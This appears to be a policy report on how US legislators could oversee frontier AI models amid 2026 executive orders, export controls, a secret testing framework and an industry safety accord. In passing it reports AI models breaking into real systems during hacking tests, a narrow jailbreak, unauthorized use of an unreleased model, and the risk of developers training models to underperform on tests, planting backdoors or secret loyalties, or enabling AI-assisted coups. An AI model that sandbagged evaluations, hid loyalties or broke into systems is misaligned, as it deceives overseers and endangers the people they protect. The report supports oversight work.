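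*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave a group of agencies 60 days to produce a voluntary framework for developers and a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director first consults other officials, including the White House's National Cyber Director.

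A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together to make critical infrastructure more secure. The order doesn't limit how much longer the public waits after those partners get the model, so the government could have it for months before a congressional aide could try it.

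Developers do not have to take part, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory license or approval for releasing a model. The order does not specify what kind of access the government gets, which could be anything from sending the model questions to holding its weights.

The test covers only hacking. A model could have a hidden objective, or help someone make a biological weapon, without becoming a covered frontier model.

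Trump said the terms are voluntary because heavy regulation would stifle American innovation. The order gives no reason for classifying the test, but there are good ones. If the questions were public, developers could train their models to score below the threshold, and foreign hackers could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. Early access gives defenders time to repair flaws before criminals get the same tool.

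But *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned that two of the voluntary terms, the review periods and the choice of trusted partners, could become requirements in practice. A developer that declined might worry about losing government contracts, or about how officials would respond when it released the model anyway.

### What the order gives to overseers

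The order does not mention Congress, GAO or inspectors general, and gives them no role. It does direct officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

An executive order cannot repeal the laws that give overseers their rights. The Defense Department's inspector general could still review how the NSA tests models, unless the defense secretary stopped the review. GAO is in a weaker position, because the NSA might call its test an analytical technique and therefore off limits to GAO. GAO would probably have had an easier time if the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI had been in charge of the testing.

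The congressional intelligence committees have the best claim, since the NSA must keep them informed of its intelligence activities. But the NSA could argue that testing a commercial product for the benefit of banks and hospitals is not an intelligence activity.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, complained on the day of the signing that the administration was redoing work it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year. *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), from his office, describes the order as a rehash of earlier proposals, including parts of the committee's intelligence bills from the previous three years. Although Congress, by that account, had ideas about frontier models well before the White House acted on them, it lacked a way to see what the White House then did.

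### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, and the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

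The department and Anthropic then negotiated in private. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners on June 26, and the department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. OpenAI also limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 model on June 26, after discussions with the administration.

The source for this account is the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Gillibrand's office. Warner and four other Democratic senators sent it to six senior officials on August 3. They wrote that the department had cited an undisclosed national security concern, which was later described as only a narrow jailbreak. They accepted that the concern may have been real, but argued that the executive branch had to keep Congress "fully apprised" of how it used its power to control exports because Congress had delegated that power.

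The senators also used the administration's argument about China against it. They argued that customers and allies who cannot predict when Washington will switch off an American model may choose a Chinese one, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. That is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but customers do have an obvious interest in a supplier that will stay available.

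To check the department's decision, a committee would have needed the prompts that got past the safeguards and the version of the model they worked on. It could then have tried the same prompts on other companies' models, to see whether the department had singled out Anthropic for a common weakness. Seven weeks after the directive, the senators were still asking which officials made such decisions, under what legal authority, and whether independent experts could take part in testing.

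The senators also asked about any case in which officials had told a developer, formally or informally, to change a model or face possible export controls. They did not allege that this had happened. If it had, the government would have been regulating models through private conversations, and Congress might have no record of the changes.

Warner's signature matters because he belongs to the Gang of Eight, the legislators who receive the most restricted briefings. Either the administration had not told him the answers, or had told him in a form he could not use in public. The letter asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

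### The framework that the White House kept secret

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Within days, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Critics worried that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start in AI (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Companies that know the rules can plan releases around them, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess.

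On September 9 a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praises the administration's efforts on AI but objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested records under the Freedom of Information Act and later sued several agencies over the framework. The group fears that the secrecy could hide corruption or the manipulation of AI models (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). There is no public evidence of either, but private access before release would be very useful to an official who wanted a model to favor the president.

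The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September.

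The case for secrecy is much weaker for the framework than for the test. Rules about who may ask for a model, for how long and on what terms would not help anyone break into a computer. If some passages describe the NSA's methods or a company's trade secrets, the White House could remove them and publish the rest. It could also show the whole document to committee staff with security clearances, which would meet most of the legislators' needs without publishing anything.

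### British testers and CAISI

In September, the administration reportedly also asked developers to stop giving British testers access to American models. It may have had a security reason, since each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. But if developers complied, American legislators would lose one of the few sources they could compare with their own government's account.

CAISI's independence also came into question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the administration had renamed the center, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Informal reporting could make oversight harder. The Commerce Department's inspector general can demand CAISI's records, but a conversation may leave none, and the White House has no inspector general.

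### Letters and subpoenas

On June 8, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked its chairman to call the treasury and commerce secretaries to a hearing on AI (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She had to ask because the chairman controls the committee's hearings. On October 6, two months after the White House finished the framework, two Democratic senators were still asking how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

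Officials can ignore letters like these with little consequence. The Freedom of Information Act does not authorize agencies to withhold records from Congress, but the Justice Department has long read "Congress" here to mean Congress acting through its chambers and committees. It treats an individual member much like any other member of the public.

The Democrats' win in the November midterm elections will change this. Republican chairs keep their powers until January 2027. From then on, Democrats will be able to call hearings, and normally issue subpoenas, in any chamber where they have the majority. Control of the House alone would not give subpoena power to the senators who wrote these letters, but House committees could demand the same documents.

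A subpoena to the White House could take years to enforce if officials claim executive privilege. A committee may be able to get the framework faster from the companies, because several of them have seen it and may have kept copies or notes. The committee would then know what the government had agreed to test, but it would also need the test results to find out whether a particular model was dangerous.

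### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House has since listed xAI as SpaceX. The accord followed several incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems during tests.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess it. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

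Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. He argued that the companies should police themselves, partly because outsiders would struggle to do it. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Outside testing is hard, but four months earlier his own order had assigned the NSA to test these models, and METR has done useful work inside developers in a few weeks.

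House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a different reason for leaving the matter to the companies. He said that technology had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in a December 2024 report by a House task force on AI, and that agreement in Congress was "elusive". If the report's advice lasted less than two years, Congress needs a permanent source of technical advice more than it needs another task force.

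Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected self-policing altogether and called for legal liability and regulation. Some signatories also thought the accord was not enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws.

### Who chooses the auditors and who reads their reports

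The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, had adopted its charter in October and told companies to report incidents. Each company is now to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

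The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor who starts on December 31 will have at most a month before that review, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The committees may therefore rely mostly on information from the companies' own staff for their first reviews.

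Each company chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to subjects where it expects to do well. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. One signatory could give a team like METR's several months inside its offices while another paid a consultant to read its policies for a week, and both could claim compliance.

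Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. But the law sets rules for those auditors' independence, a regulator inspects their work, and investors can read their opinions. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. None of the commitments announced in December requires a company to show the report to the government, Congress or the public.

At the same meeting, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Legislators might well want to check that claim. A committee responsible for banking or defense would need to see the discoveries and have a cryptographer on hand before it could agree.

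## What wider access would put at risk, and how the risk could be limited

Each additional office with access to a frontier model gives spies and criminals another place to attack. How much they could gain depends on what the office holds. They could gain much less from a committee aide who can only send questions to a model than from an audit office with a copy of the weights.

### What could be lost

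| What could be lost | Who would suffer | Access that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and anyone a thief attacks with the model | A copy of the weights, or white-box access on machines from which files can leave |
| The abilities of a restricted model | Owners of systems it could help someone attack | Any use of the model, including black-box access, and especially with the safeguards off |
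| Trade secrets, such as training methods | The developer | White-box access, internal documents and interviews with staff |
| Classified tests and their results | The agencies that ran the tests, and anyone with a flaw still to repair | Reading the results, with or without access to the model |
| Legislators' own questions | The legislators, their informants and the inquiry itself | Any use of a system that someone else runs |

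Theft of a model's weights would be the worst risk of wider access, because nobody can take back a stolen copy and the thief could train it to stop refusing requests.

Black-box access keeps the model's weights on the developer's computers and gives testers only the model's answers. A rival can train its own model to imitate those answers, a process called distillation, but this copies only some of the model's behavior and usually takes far more answers than an audit would produce. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, mainly by exploiting word probabilities that the company's interface returned. They could not recover the other layers, and a developer can withhold those probabilities from testers who don't need them.

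A developer can give white-box access without handing over a copy of the model. Someone working on the developer's machines can examine the weights without being able to copy them elsewhere.

Any use of a restricted model exposes its abilities, as Anthropic found in April 2026. The Next Web reported that a small group on a private Discord channel began using Claude Mythos Preview without permission on the day the company announced it. The group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and neither account suggests that it obtained the weights. The group still had access when Bloomberg first reported the story on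 April 21.

The harm one more misused account could do depends on what other models can already do. In June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government about its restrictions on Anthropic. The Associated Press (2026) quoted them as saying that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". If they were right, a misused account would add less danger than the restrictions implied. But some signatories worked for companies that wanted the restrictions lifted, and the argument is weaker for a model well ahead of its rivals.

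An overseer could also do harm by accident. According to Anthropic, the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. An audit office that asked for a model without those safeguards would have to make sure its test network was isolated from real systems.

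### Breaches of legislative bodies

Between January and September 2024, hackers accessed emails between congressional offices and staff at the Library of Congress, which includes CRS. Associated Press' *Library of Congress says an adversary hacked some emails* reported that the Library blamed an unnamed "adversary" and had fixed the weakness. It isn't clear how many emails the hackers saw. CRS handled more than 76,000 requests in 2023, according to teiss' *Hackers breach Library of Congress' congressional research service emails in a cyberattack*, so nine months of its email could reveal a lot about what legislators were investigating.

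The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost, confirmed a breach in November 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Congressional Budget Office Systems Hacked, Probe Underway* (2025) noted that CBO's network holds private communications with lawmakers about legislation, including national security bills. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told a House committee that the office had removed the hackers, who had accessed some of its email.

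The breach also did some damage to CBO's work with Congress. The Record's *CBO director testifies that hackers have been expelled from email systems* (2025) reported that members were allegedly wary of communicating with the office the following week. No member asked Swagel more about the attack at the hearing, though he had already said he would give further details only in private.

In January 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that hackers linked to China had accessed email systems used by staff of four House committees. Nusca (2026), in *'Salt Typhoon' hackers accessed email of U.S. congressional committee staff*, identifies the committees as those dealing with China, foreign affairs, intelligence and the armed services, and says it was unclear whether the hackers had read the messages. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and a Chinese embassy spokesman condemned it as unfounded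 (*China hacked email systems of US congressional committee staffers, FT reports*, 2026).

A later case was less serious for Congress than it first looked. On August 26, 2026, the Justice Department named the Senate among the victims of a Chinese hacking group. Two days later, it said instead that the Senate was among the group's "targets" (Vicens and Satter, 2026, *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*).

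### Breaches of agencies and companies

The same group had more success against the executive branch. An FBI agent's affidavit, described by CTV News, lists three Energy Department national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and another health agency as victims. The hacking began in 2018 and continued into 2026. Chinese hackers also hacked the Treasury in late 2024, according to the Department of Justice. In the summer of 2026, intruders got into an unclassified Homeland Security network that helped support World Cup matches, according to a senator cited by DiMolfetta (2026) in *House committee wants details on DHS network hack*.

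These cases show that hackers have obtained some of what legislatures hold, and that a secret left with an agency or company isn't necessarily safe either. They can't show which branch is safer, because the executive has far more computers to attack and a body that looks harder for intruders will find more of them. The three confirmed or reported breaches at Congress and its support offices involved email, and none of the accounts describes a break-in at one of Congress's secure rooms. An overseer should therefore keep a model's test results out of ordinary email, but this record gives little reason to stop the overseer's staff from reading them in a secure room.

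Classified networks may also be less secure than either branch had assumed. At a public hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) later gave a milder account from an unnamed official, who said that the model had identified flaws within hours in tests with the intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly.

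### Does Congress leak more?

Legislators may also reveal secrets on purpose. Warner publicly disclosed the Mythos test, although it is unclear whether that information was classified. An executive branch official corrected him anonymously, so in this case disclosures came from both branches.

The evidence on whether Congress or the executive branch leaks more is old and often comes from people with a stake in the answer. In a 1986 speech, Dave Durenberger, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that executive branch officials were largely to blame for leaks (Engelberg 1986, *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches*). He pointed out in the speech, which the Los Angeles Times also covered in *Administration Security Leaks Criticized*, that his own staff could speak to reporters only on the record or through a press officer. A year later the Senate Ethics Committee declined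 to investigate reports that Durenberger himself had leaked classified information about American spying, according to Fox News' *Congressional Leaks*.

Individual leaks are hard to trace. In 1988 *The Washington Post* revealed that President Reagan had authorized covert action against the Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega. A White House aide told *Time* that the leak proved "you can't tell Congress anything without it leaking". The two senior senators on the intelligence committee replied that reporters had asked them about the operation before the committee was briefed, and accused the administration of setting them up. The newspaper's editors said they had sources in both Congress and the executive branch.

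Surveys and investigations don't settle whether Congress or the executive branch leaks more. Martin Linsky of Harvard interviewed almost 500 White House officials and members of Congress who had served between the Johnson and Reagan administrations. About 42 percent said they had given confidential information to reporters, according to Time, but this figure combines the two branches, and confidential information is not always classified. Between September 2001 and February 2008, the FBI opened and closed 85 investigations into leaks of classified intelligence to the media. The Federation of American Scientists reported that none reached prosecution. Prosecutors may have had several reasons, but the lack of prosecutions suggests that nobody could reliably sort those leaks by branch.

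There seems to be no sound comparison of how often congressional committees and agencies leak secrets. One would have to adjust for how many people knew each secret, because far more people hold clearances in the executive branch than in Congress.

In AI, leaks are mainly a risk for test results and trade secrets. An aide can describe a test result to a reporter over the phone, but model weights are too large to share that way.

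### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each office holding a secret has a one percent chance of a breach in any year, and that the breaches are independent. If ten offices hold the secret, the chance that at least one has a breach within a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. Over five years, the chance rises to about 39 percent.

The one percent is only an example, and it is probably too low for congressional email. The calculation also assumes that the offices' risks are independent, but the offices share software, suppliers and contractors. If all ten also used a contractor with a separate five percent chance of exposing the secret, the total risk would rise from 9.6 to about 14.1 percent. Replacing that contractor would reduce the risk more than removing four of the offices. The group that got into Mythos Preview benefited from this kind of connection by using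 information stolen from a different company.

One careless office can also add more risk than many careful ones. An eleventh office with a ten percent risk would raise the total risk from 9.6 to 18.6 percent, slightly more than adding ten offices with a one percent risk each.

The calculation's biggest flaw is that it treats all the offices as holding the same thing. Suppose that losing the weights would do 100 units of harm and losing a summary of test results would do one. If only the developer holds the weights and nobody else holds anything, the expected harm is one unit a year. Giving nine overseers the summary raises it to about 1.09, while giving them the weights raises it to about 9.6. Nearly all the extra danger comes from sharing the weights, which most kinds of oversight don't require.

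A breach calculation also leaves out what additional overseers might find. Anthropic discovered the fourth hacking incident only because it was gathering transcripts for METR. An eleventh careful office would add about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of a breach. Whether the added risk is worth taking depends on how likely the office is to catch something the others missed, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

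### Testing on the developer's premises

The best way to protect the weights is to leave them with the developer. An overseer's staff could work in the developer's offices and on its machines, as METR's six employees do at Anthropic.

The developer could also limit how much data leaves the building. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An auditor needs 30,000 answers to find a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs, and at 2,000 tokens each, those answers come to about 240 megabytes of text. That is about 1/4,000 of the model's size, so a limit could let the auditor take the results out while making it very slow to steal the weights the same way.

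But the overseer gives up a good deal of independence, as the Senate's investigators did on the CIA's network. The developer can watch the work and could supply a different version of the model from the one its customers use. A visiting team can also lose access after a disagreement unless it has a legal right to be there.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing especially sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on-site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarize or analyze information that is too sensitive to share directly. But if only two of eight auditors have read a document, the other six have to trust their judgment. An AI summary is only as reliable as the model that writes it, and if the developer supplies that model, the auditors again have to trust the developer.

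Companies already accept some of these risks for other purposes. Brundage and colleagues note that companies share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. An AI developer has more to lose than most companies, but it could use many of the same contracts and precautions.

### Secure rooms and cleared staff

The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes Congress's rules for keeping secrets. Under the House's security manual, staff may store top-secret material only in a certified secure room. The Senate forbids storing it in senators' personal offices. A committee could read an agency's test results in a certified room, or use a terminal there to query a model on the developer's servers.

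A secure room makes theft and casual leaks less likely, but it also makes it harder to consult an outside expert or compare results with work done elsewhere. The House intelligence committee sets rules on whether members of other committees who read its material may take notes or bring cleared staff. Without notes or staff, a legislator reading a technical report on a model would be nearly as isolated as Senator Rockefeller was in 2003.

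Clearances limit access to people who have passed an investigation. Each House member may have no more than two cleared aides. Neither may see sensitive compartmented information, which covers much of the most closely held intelligence and could well include the details of the NSA's tests. The House also does not allow interim clearances for staff, so a newly hired AI engineer would have to wait for a full one.

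Committee staff can get wider access, but in both chambers the committee's chair has to request the clearance. A senior minority member who wanted an engineer to examine the administration's test results would need the cooperation of a chair from the other party, which may well be the president's. Even if the chair agreed, the executive branch could leave the engineer off its list for a particular program.

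### Who keeps the logs

Logging every question makes misuse easier to catch. If someone steals an aide's password and asks for ways to attack a bank, the log will record it. But somebody has to read the log, as the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview suggests.

The log of a committee's questions can also reveal what the committee suspects. The chamber's own security office could reduce this risk by keeping the log and showing the developer parts of it only after a suspected breach. The developer's computers would still have to process each question, so this protection would depend partly on the developer keeping its promise not to look. Special hardware can hide a computation from the machine's owner, but then the developer could not watch for misuse, so the overseer would have to.

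Decoy questions are an easier precaution. If a committee sends the same 200 questions, including decoys, to every developer's model, the developers can't easily tell which answers the committee cares about. This works well for routine comparisons, but less well when an investigator has to follow up on one strange answer.

### Waiting for access, or seeing only the results

A government could also let overseers use a model only after defenders had repaired the flaws it found. This would protect against misuse while the model was most dangerous. But if a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, a 90-day delay would leave overseers only about 20 days with each model before the next. An agency might also have bought the model before the delay ended. The delay makes more sense for people who want to use the model than for auditors reading test results, who could start immediately because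 that access wouldn't let them attack anything.

Giving overseers only a summary of the results creates the least security risk, because a thief could do little with it. But overseers cannot tell from the summary alone whether it is right. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, the examples missing from the public version changed METR's view of the company's monitoring.

An overseer could get some of this benefit by reading a random sample of the underlying records in a secure room. If one record in ten contradicts the summary, a sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one that does. The overseer itself has to choose the sample, from a complete list that the agency cannot quietly change.

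### Security standards for weights

In 2024 the research organization RAND proposed five security levels for organizations that hold model weights. An organization at the lowest level can probably stop amateur attackers, while one at the highest could withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. A shared scale like this would let a legislature check whether its audit office was less secure than the developer, rather than debate in general terms whether Congress can keep secrets.

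A high security standard would be expensive, and few legislative offices could meet it soon. They would need to meet it only if they wanted their own copy of the weights. An office that sends questions to a model on the developer's servers needs to protect its password, results and notes, which is much easier.

Security requirements can threaten oversight, because whoever certifies an office's compliance can deny that office access. An agency might insist that GAO meet a security standard the developer itself had not met. Applying the same standard to everyone who holds the model weights, including the developer's cloud suppliers and the agencies themselves, would make it harder to use certification to exclude an office.

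### Leaving one branch alone with the models

Restricting access is also risky, because it can leave a few people with abilities that nobody else has. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group with exclusive access to very advanced AI could use it to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but a leader with millions of AI systems to plan, hack, design weapons and write propaganda might need far fewer people. According to the paper, company heads or officials might demand exclusive access on security grounds, so outsiders might be unable to tell a reasonable precaution from an early step towards a coup.

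The argument depends on AI surpassing top human experts at the skills needed to seize power, which the paper said was far beyond the systems of April 2025. Models have become much better at hacking since then, but a coup would also require control of institutions, people or weapons. A coup is a more speculative danger than the theft of weights, but it would probably be worse.

Forethought recommends both strong security and wider access, which conflict less than they seem to. Security that works even against a company's senior executives would stop them from secretly using a version without safeguards. Sharing a model's capabilities with several independent parties would keep any single group from getting far ahead of everyone who might resist it. Black-box access can provide much of this sharing without another copy of the weights. Forethought also recommends that governments build technical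 capacity in the legislature as well as the executive.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) similarly worry that a company could accumulate power with models it uses only internally, without anyone outside noticing. They recommend several tiers of access, possibly with security clearances, and sharing information about the models' abilities with cleared company staff and "relevant government agencies". This would help a government oversee a company, but it would not help a legislature oversee the executive if the information went only to executive agencies.

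In June 2026, a US export directive suddenly changed who had access to Anthropic's Mythos. It left the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, without the model, while Cisco, the security company Dragos and some other early testers kept the preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). An overseer whose access depended on the executive branch's permission could lose it in the same way, perhaps in the middle of an investigation.

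Breaches are easier to document than abuses of exclusive access. Security officials can point to stolen emails and count the offices that hold a secret. If an administration misused a model that only it could examine, the other branches might see no sign of it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that exclusive access is safe.

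## Proposals for overseers with their own access, and the objections to them

Two think tanks have made the main arguments for giving legislators, or an office that works for them, their own access to frontier models. Forethought wants legislators to be able to use whatever a president or a company's chief executive can use. The Foundation for American Innovation wants an office outside the executive branch to examine models, because it doubts that any administration would look hard for models loyal to itself.

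### The same access as a president

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups proposes different levels of access for different AI abilities. The executive and the legislature would jointly oversee AI that can design weapons, which would not be shared widely. Hacking abilities would go first to people who protect critical systems, including the systems of organizations that oversee AI developers. The report proposes equal access to AI for general intellectual work and strategy, which covers planning, forecasting, persuasion, election campaigns, and advice on which deals and alliances to make.

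Forethought would have developers release these abilities to the public wherever possible. If a developer holds them back, Forethought says "trusted actors" should get the same level of access as the head of state and the developer's executives. Its suggested list includes the developer's board and many of its employees, auditors, regulators, officials and legislators from several parties, trusted foreign governments, journalists and academics. If these people can't use an ability, they should at least be able to monitor how others use it.

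The argument is about a trade-off between the risk of a coup and the risk that a dangerous ability spreads to terrorists or foreign enemies. A coup is most likely when only one person or small group has the ability. Withholding it from everybody works only if nobody can get around the model's safeguards, because anyone who did would become its sole user. Forethought also thinks that strategic advice, unlike weapon designs, is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe even if everyone has it.

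This matters only if AI advice is much better than human advice and someone keeps the best models to themselves long enough to use the advantage. Forethought says it is unclear how large AI's advantage in politics and strategy will be. The June 2026 executive order lets the government have a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, which is a short head start. A company's head start can be longer. Anthropic has disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release, although nothing suggests the model was especially good at strategy.

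Overseers with the same access as developers may still be able to do less with it. A senator with a login can ask one question at a time, while a developer with its own data centers can run thousands of copies of the same model for a month. Forethought notes this problem. "The same level of access" would be of little use without computing power, and of even less use if an administration limited it to a few party leaders without their staff, as it can with briefings on covert action.

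Legislators would also be tempted to use a strategy model to keep their seats. Forethought wants a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests, but its list of trusted actors includes sitting legislators and not their challengers. Congress could reduce the temptation by having a nonpartisan office run the model for members and keep a log that both parties could read.

Using a model also reveals little about whose interests it serves. If someone had trained a secret loyalty into it, every legislator who relied on it would get advice slanted the same way.

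### Testing for loyalty to the administration

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* covers general ideological bias, backdoors that a specific trigger sets off, and secret loyalties, where a model helps a particular person or organization whenever it can.

The executive branch has good reason to test AI models for loyalty to a foreign government or to the developer, and CAISI and the NSA can do so. These agencies have much less reason to test for loyalty to the president they work for. The administration can also encourage that loyalty through its power to award large contracts, control exports of the chips that developers need, enforce antitrust law, and decide which products are secure enough for agencies to buy.

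Companies that depend on a regulator learn to guess what it wants, so no official would have to give an order. In a newsletter version of the piece, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman add that a company might bias its model without being asked if it expected faster approval or an advantage in winning a contract. Testing gives officials another way to influence a model, because people who check its behavior can also tell the company what they would like changed.

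They cite a precedent from the pandemic, when the Biden White House pressed social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. Meanwhile, officials talked publicly about weakening the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Two lower courts found this was probably unconstitutional coercion. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

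The episode makes pressure on AI companies easy to believe, but a secret loyalty is harder to arrange than the deletion of a post. A company can soften its model's answers about a president through many small training choices without anyone conspiring, whereas a backdoor takes deliberate work by people who would know what they were doing and might tell a reporter. The argument that companies guess what officials want is therefore a better reason to test models for bias than for backdoors. There is no public evidence that an administration has asked for a backdoor or a secret loyalty.

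The Foundation for American Innovation also overstates the executive branch's control of testing. It writes that every institution able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive, but METR now works inside Anthropic, and other private groups test models before release. But those groups depend on invitations, and METR's published reviews have dealt with other risks. The executive branch also has more than one set of interests. An inspector general might look for a bias that the White House would rather leave alone, and a new administration would be eager to find loyalty to the previous one.

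Congress has mixed motives too, since a majority from the president's party may not want to know whether a model favors the president. An office that tested every widely used model on a fixed schedule would not need a majority to request each test.

Dillingham and colleagues expect developers to cooperate, because a company that allows independent tests could truthfully tell an official who wanted a backdoor that nobody could insert one undetected. Current methods cannot support that claim, because auditors in the hidden-objectives experiment and its follow-ups often missed the planted goal. A company could still say that the risk of discovery was too high, and that might be enough to dissuade the official.

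### What an office of Congress may lawfully do

An office that answers to Congress may examine and report, but it may not execute the law. The leading case is *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which concerned the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, a 1985 law that set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If the deficit was going to exceed the limit, GAO's comptroller general worked out how much to cut from each program, and the president had to order exactly those cuts.

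The Supreme Court struck this down by seven votes to two. Congress could remove the comptroller general by joint resolution, for reasons such as inefficiency or neglect of duty, so Chief Justice Burger reasoned for the majority that Congress controlled the office. In his view, the comptroller general would be executing the 1985 law by interpreting it and binding the president to the result, so Congress would in effect be carrying out a law as well as writing it. Justice White argued in dissent that removal was a weak threat, because a joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and that Congress had never removed a comptroller general.

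In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court had already said that officials appointed by Congress could gather information, much as a committee does, but could not sue people to enforce the law. A testing unit in GAO could therefore run models, read records, publish its results and recommend that an agency stop using a product, but it could not license developers, fine them or delay a release.

Congress would also have to be careful about the consequences it attached to a bad result. If a law barred agencies from using any model that failed GAO's test, GAO's finding would bind the president much as its budget cuts had in 1985. A law requiring the agency to answer the finding publicly within 30 days would be much safer.

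The Foundation for American Innovation also suggests a new body with similar protection from the president. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026, Congress probably cannot stop the president from firing the body's leaders if the body has enforcement powers, such as the power to order a model off the market. Congress can still protect them if the body only tests models.

The president has some influence over GAO too. The president nominates the comptroller general, with advice from a commission of congressional leaders, and the Senate confirms the choice for a 15-year term. GAO had only an acting head in 2026, so its next permanent head will be a president's nominee. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, who considered it an open question whether GAO could stay independent of the White House.

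### Offices inside Congress

A model-testing unit in GAO would come closest to full technical parity. The Foundation for American Innovation wants the unit to have a legal right to test the models agencies use, along with the commercial models that most government offices run. More funding could provide the staff and computing, but access would need a new law, because GAO's existing rights mostly cover records. The law would have to define that access, because a right to "test" through an ordinary account would let GAO find little more than a customer could.

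None of the bills and drafts below would create such a unit, but several would strengthen Congress in other ways.

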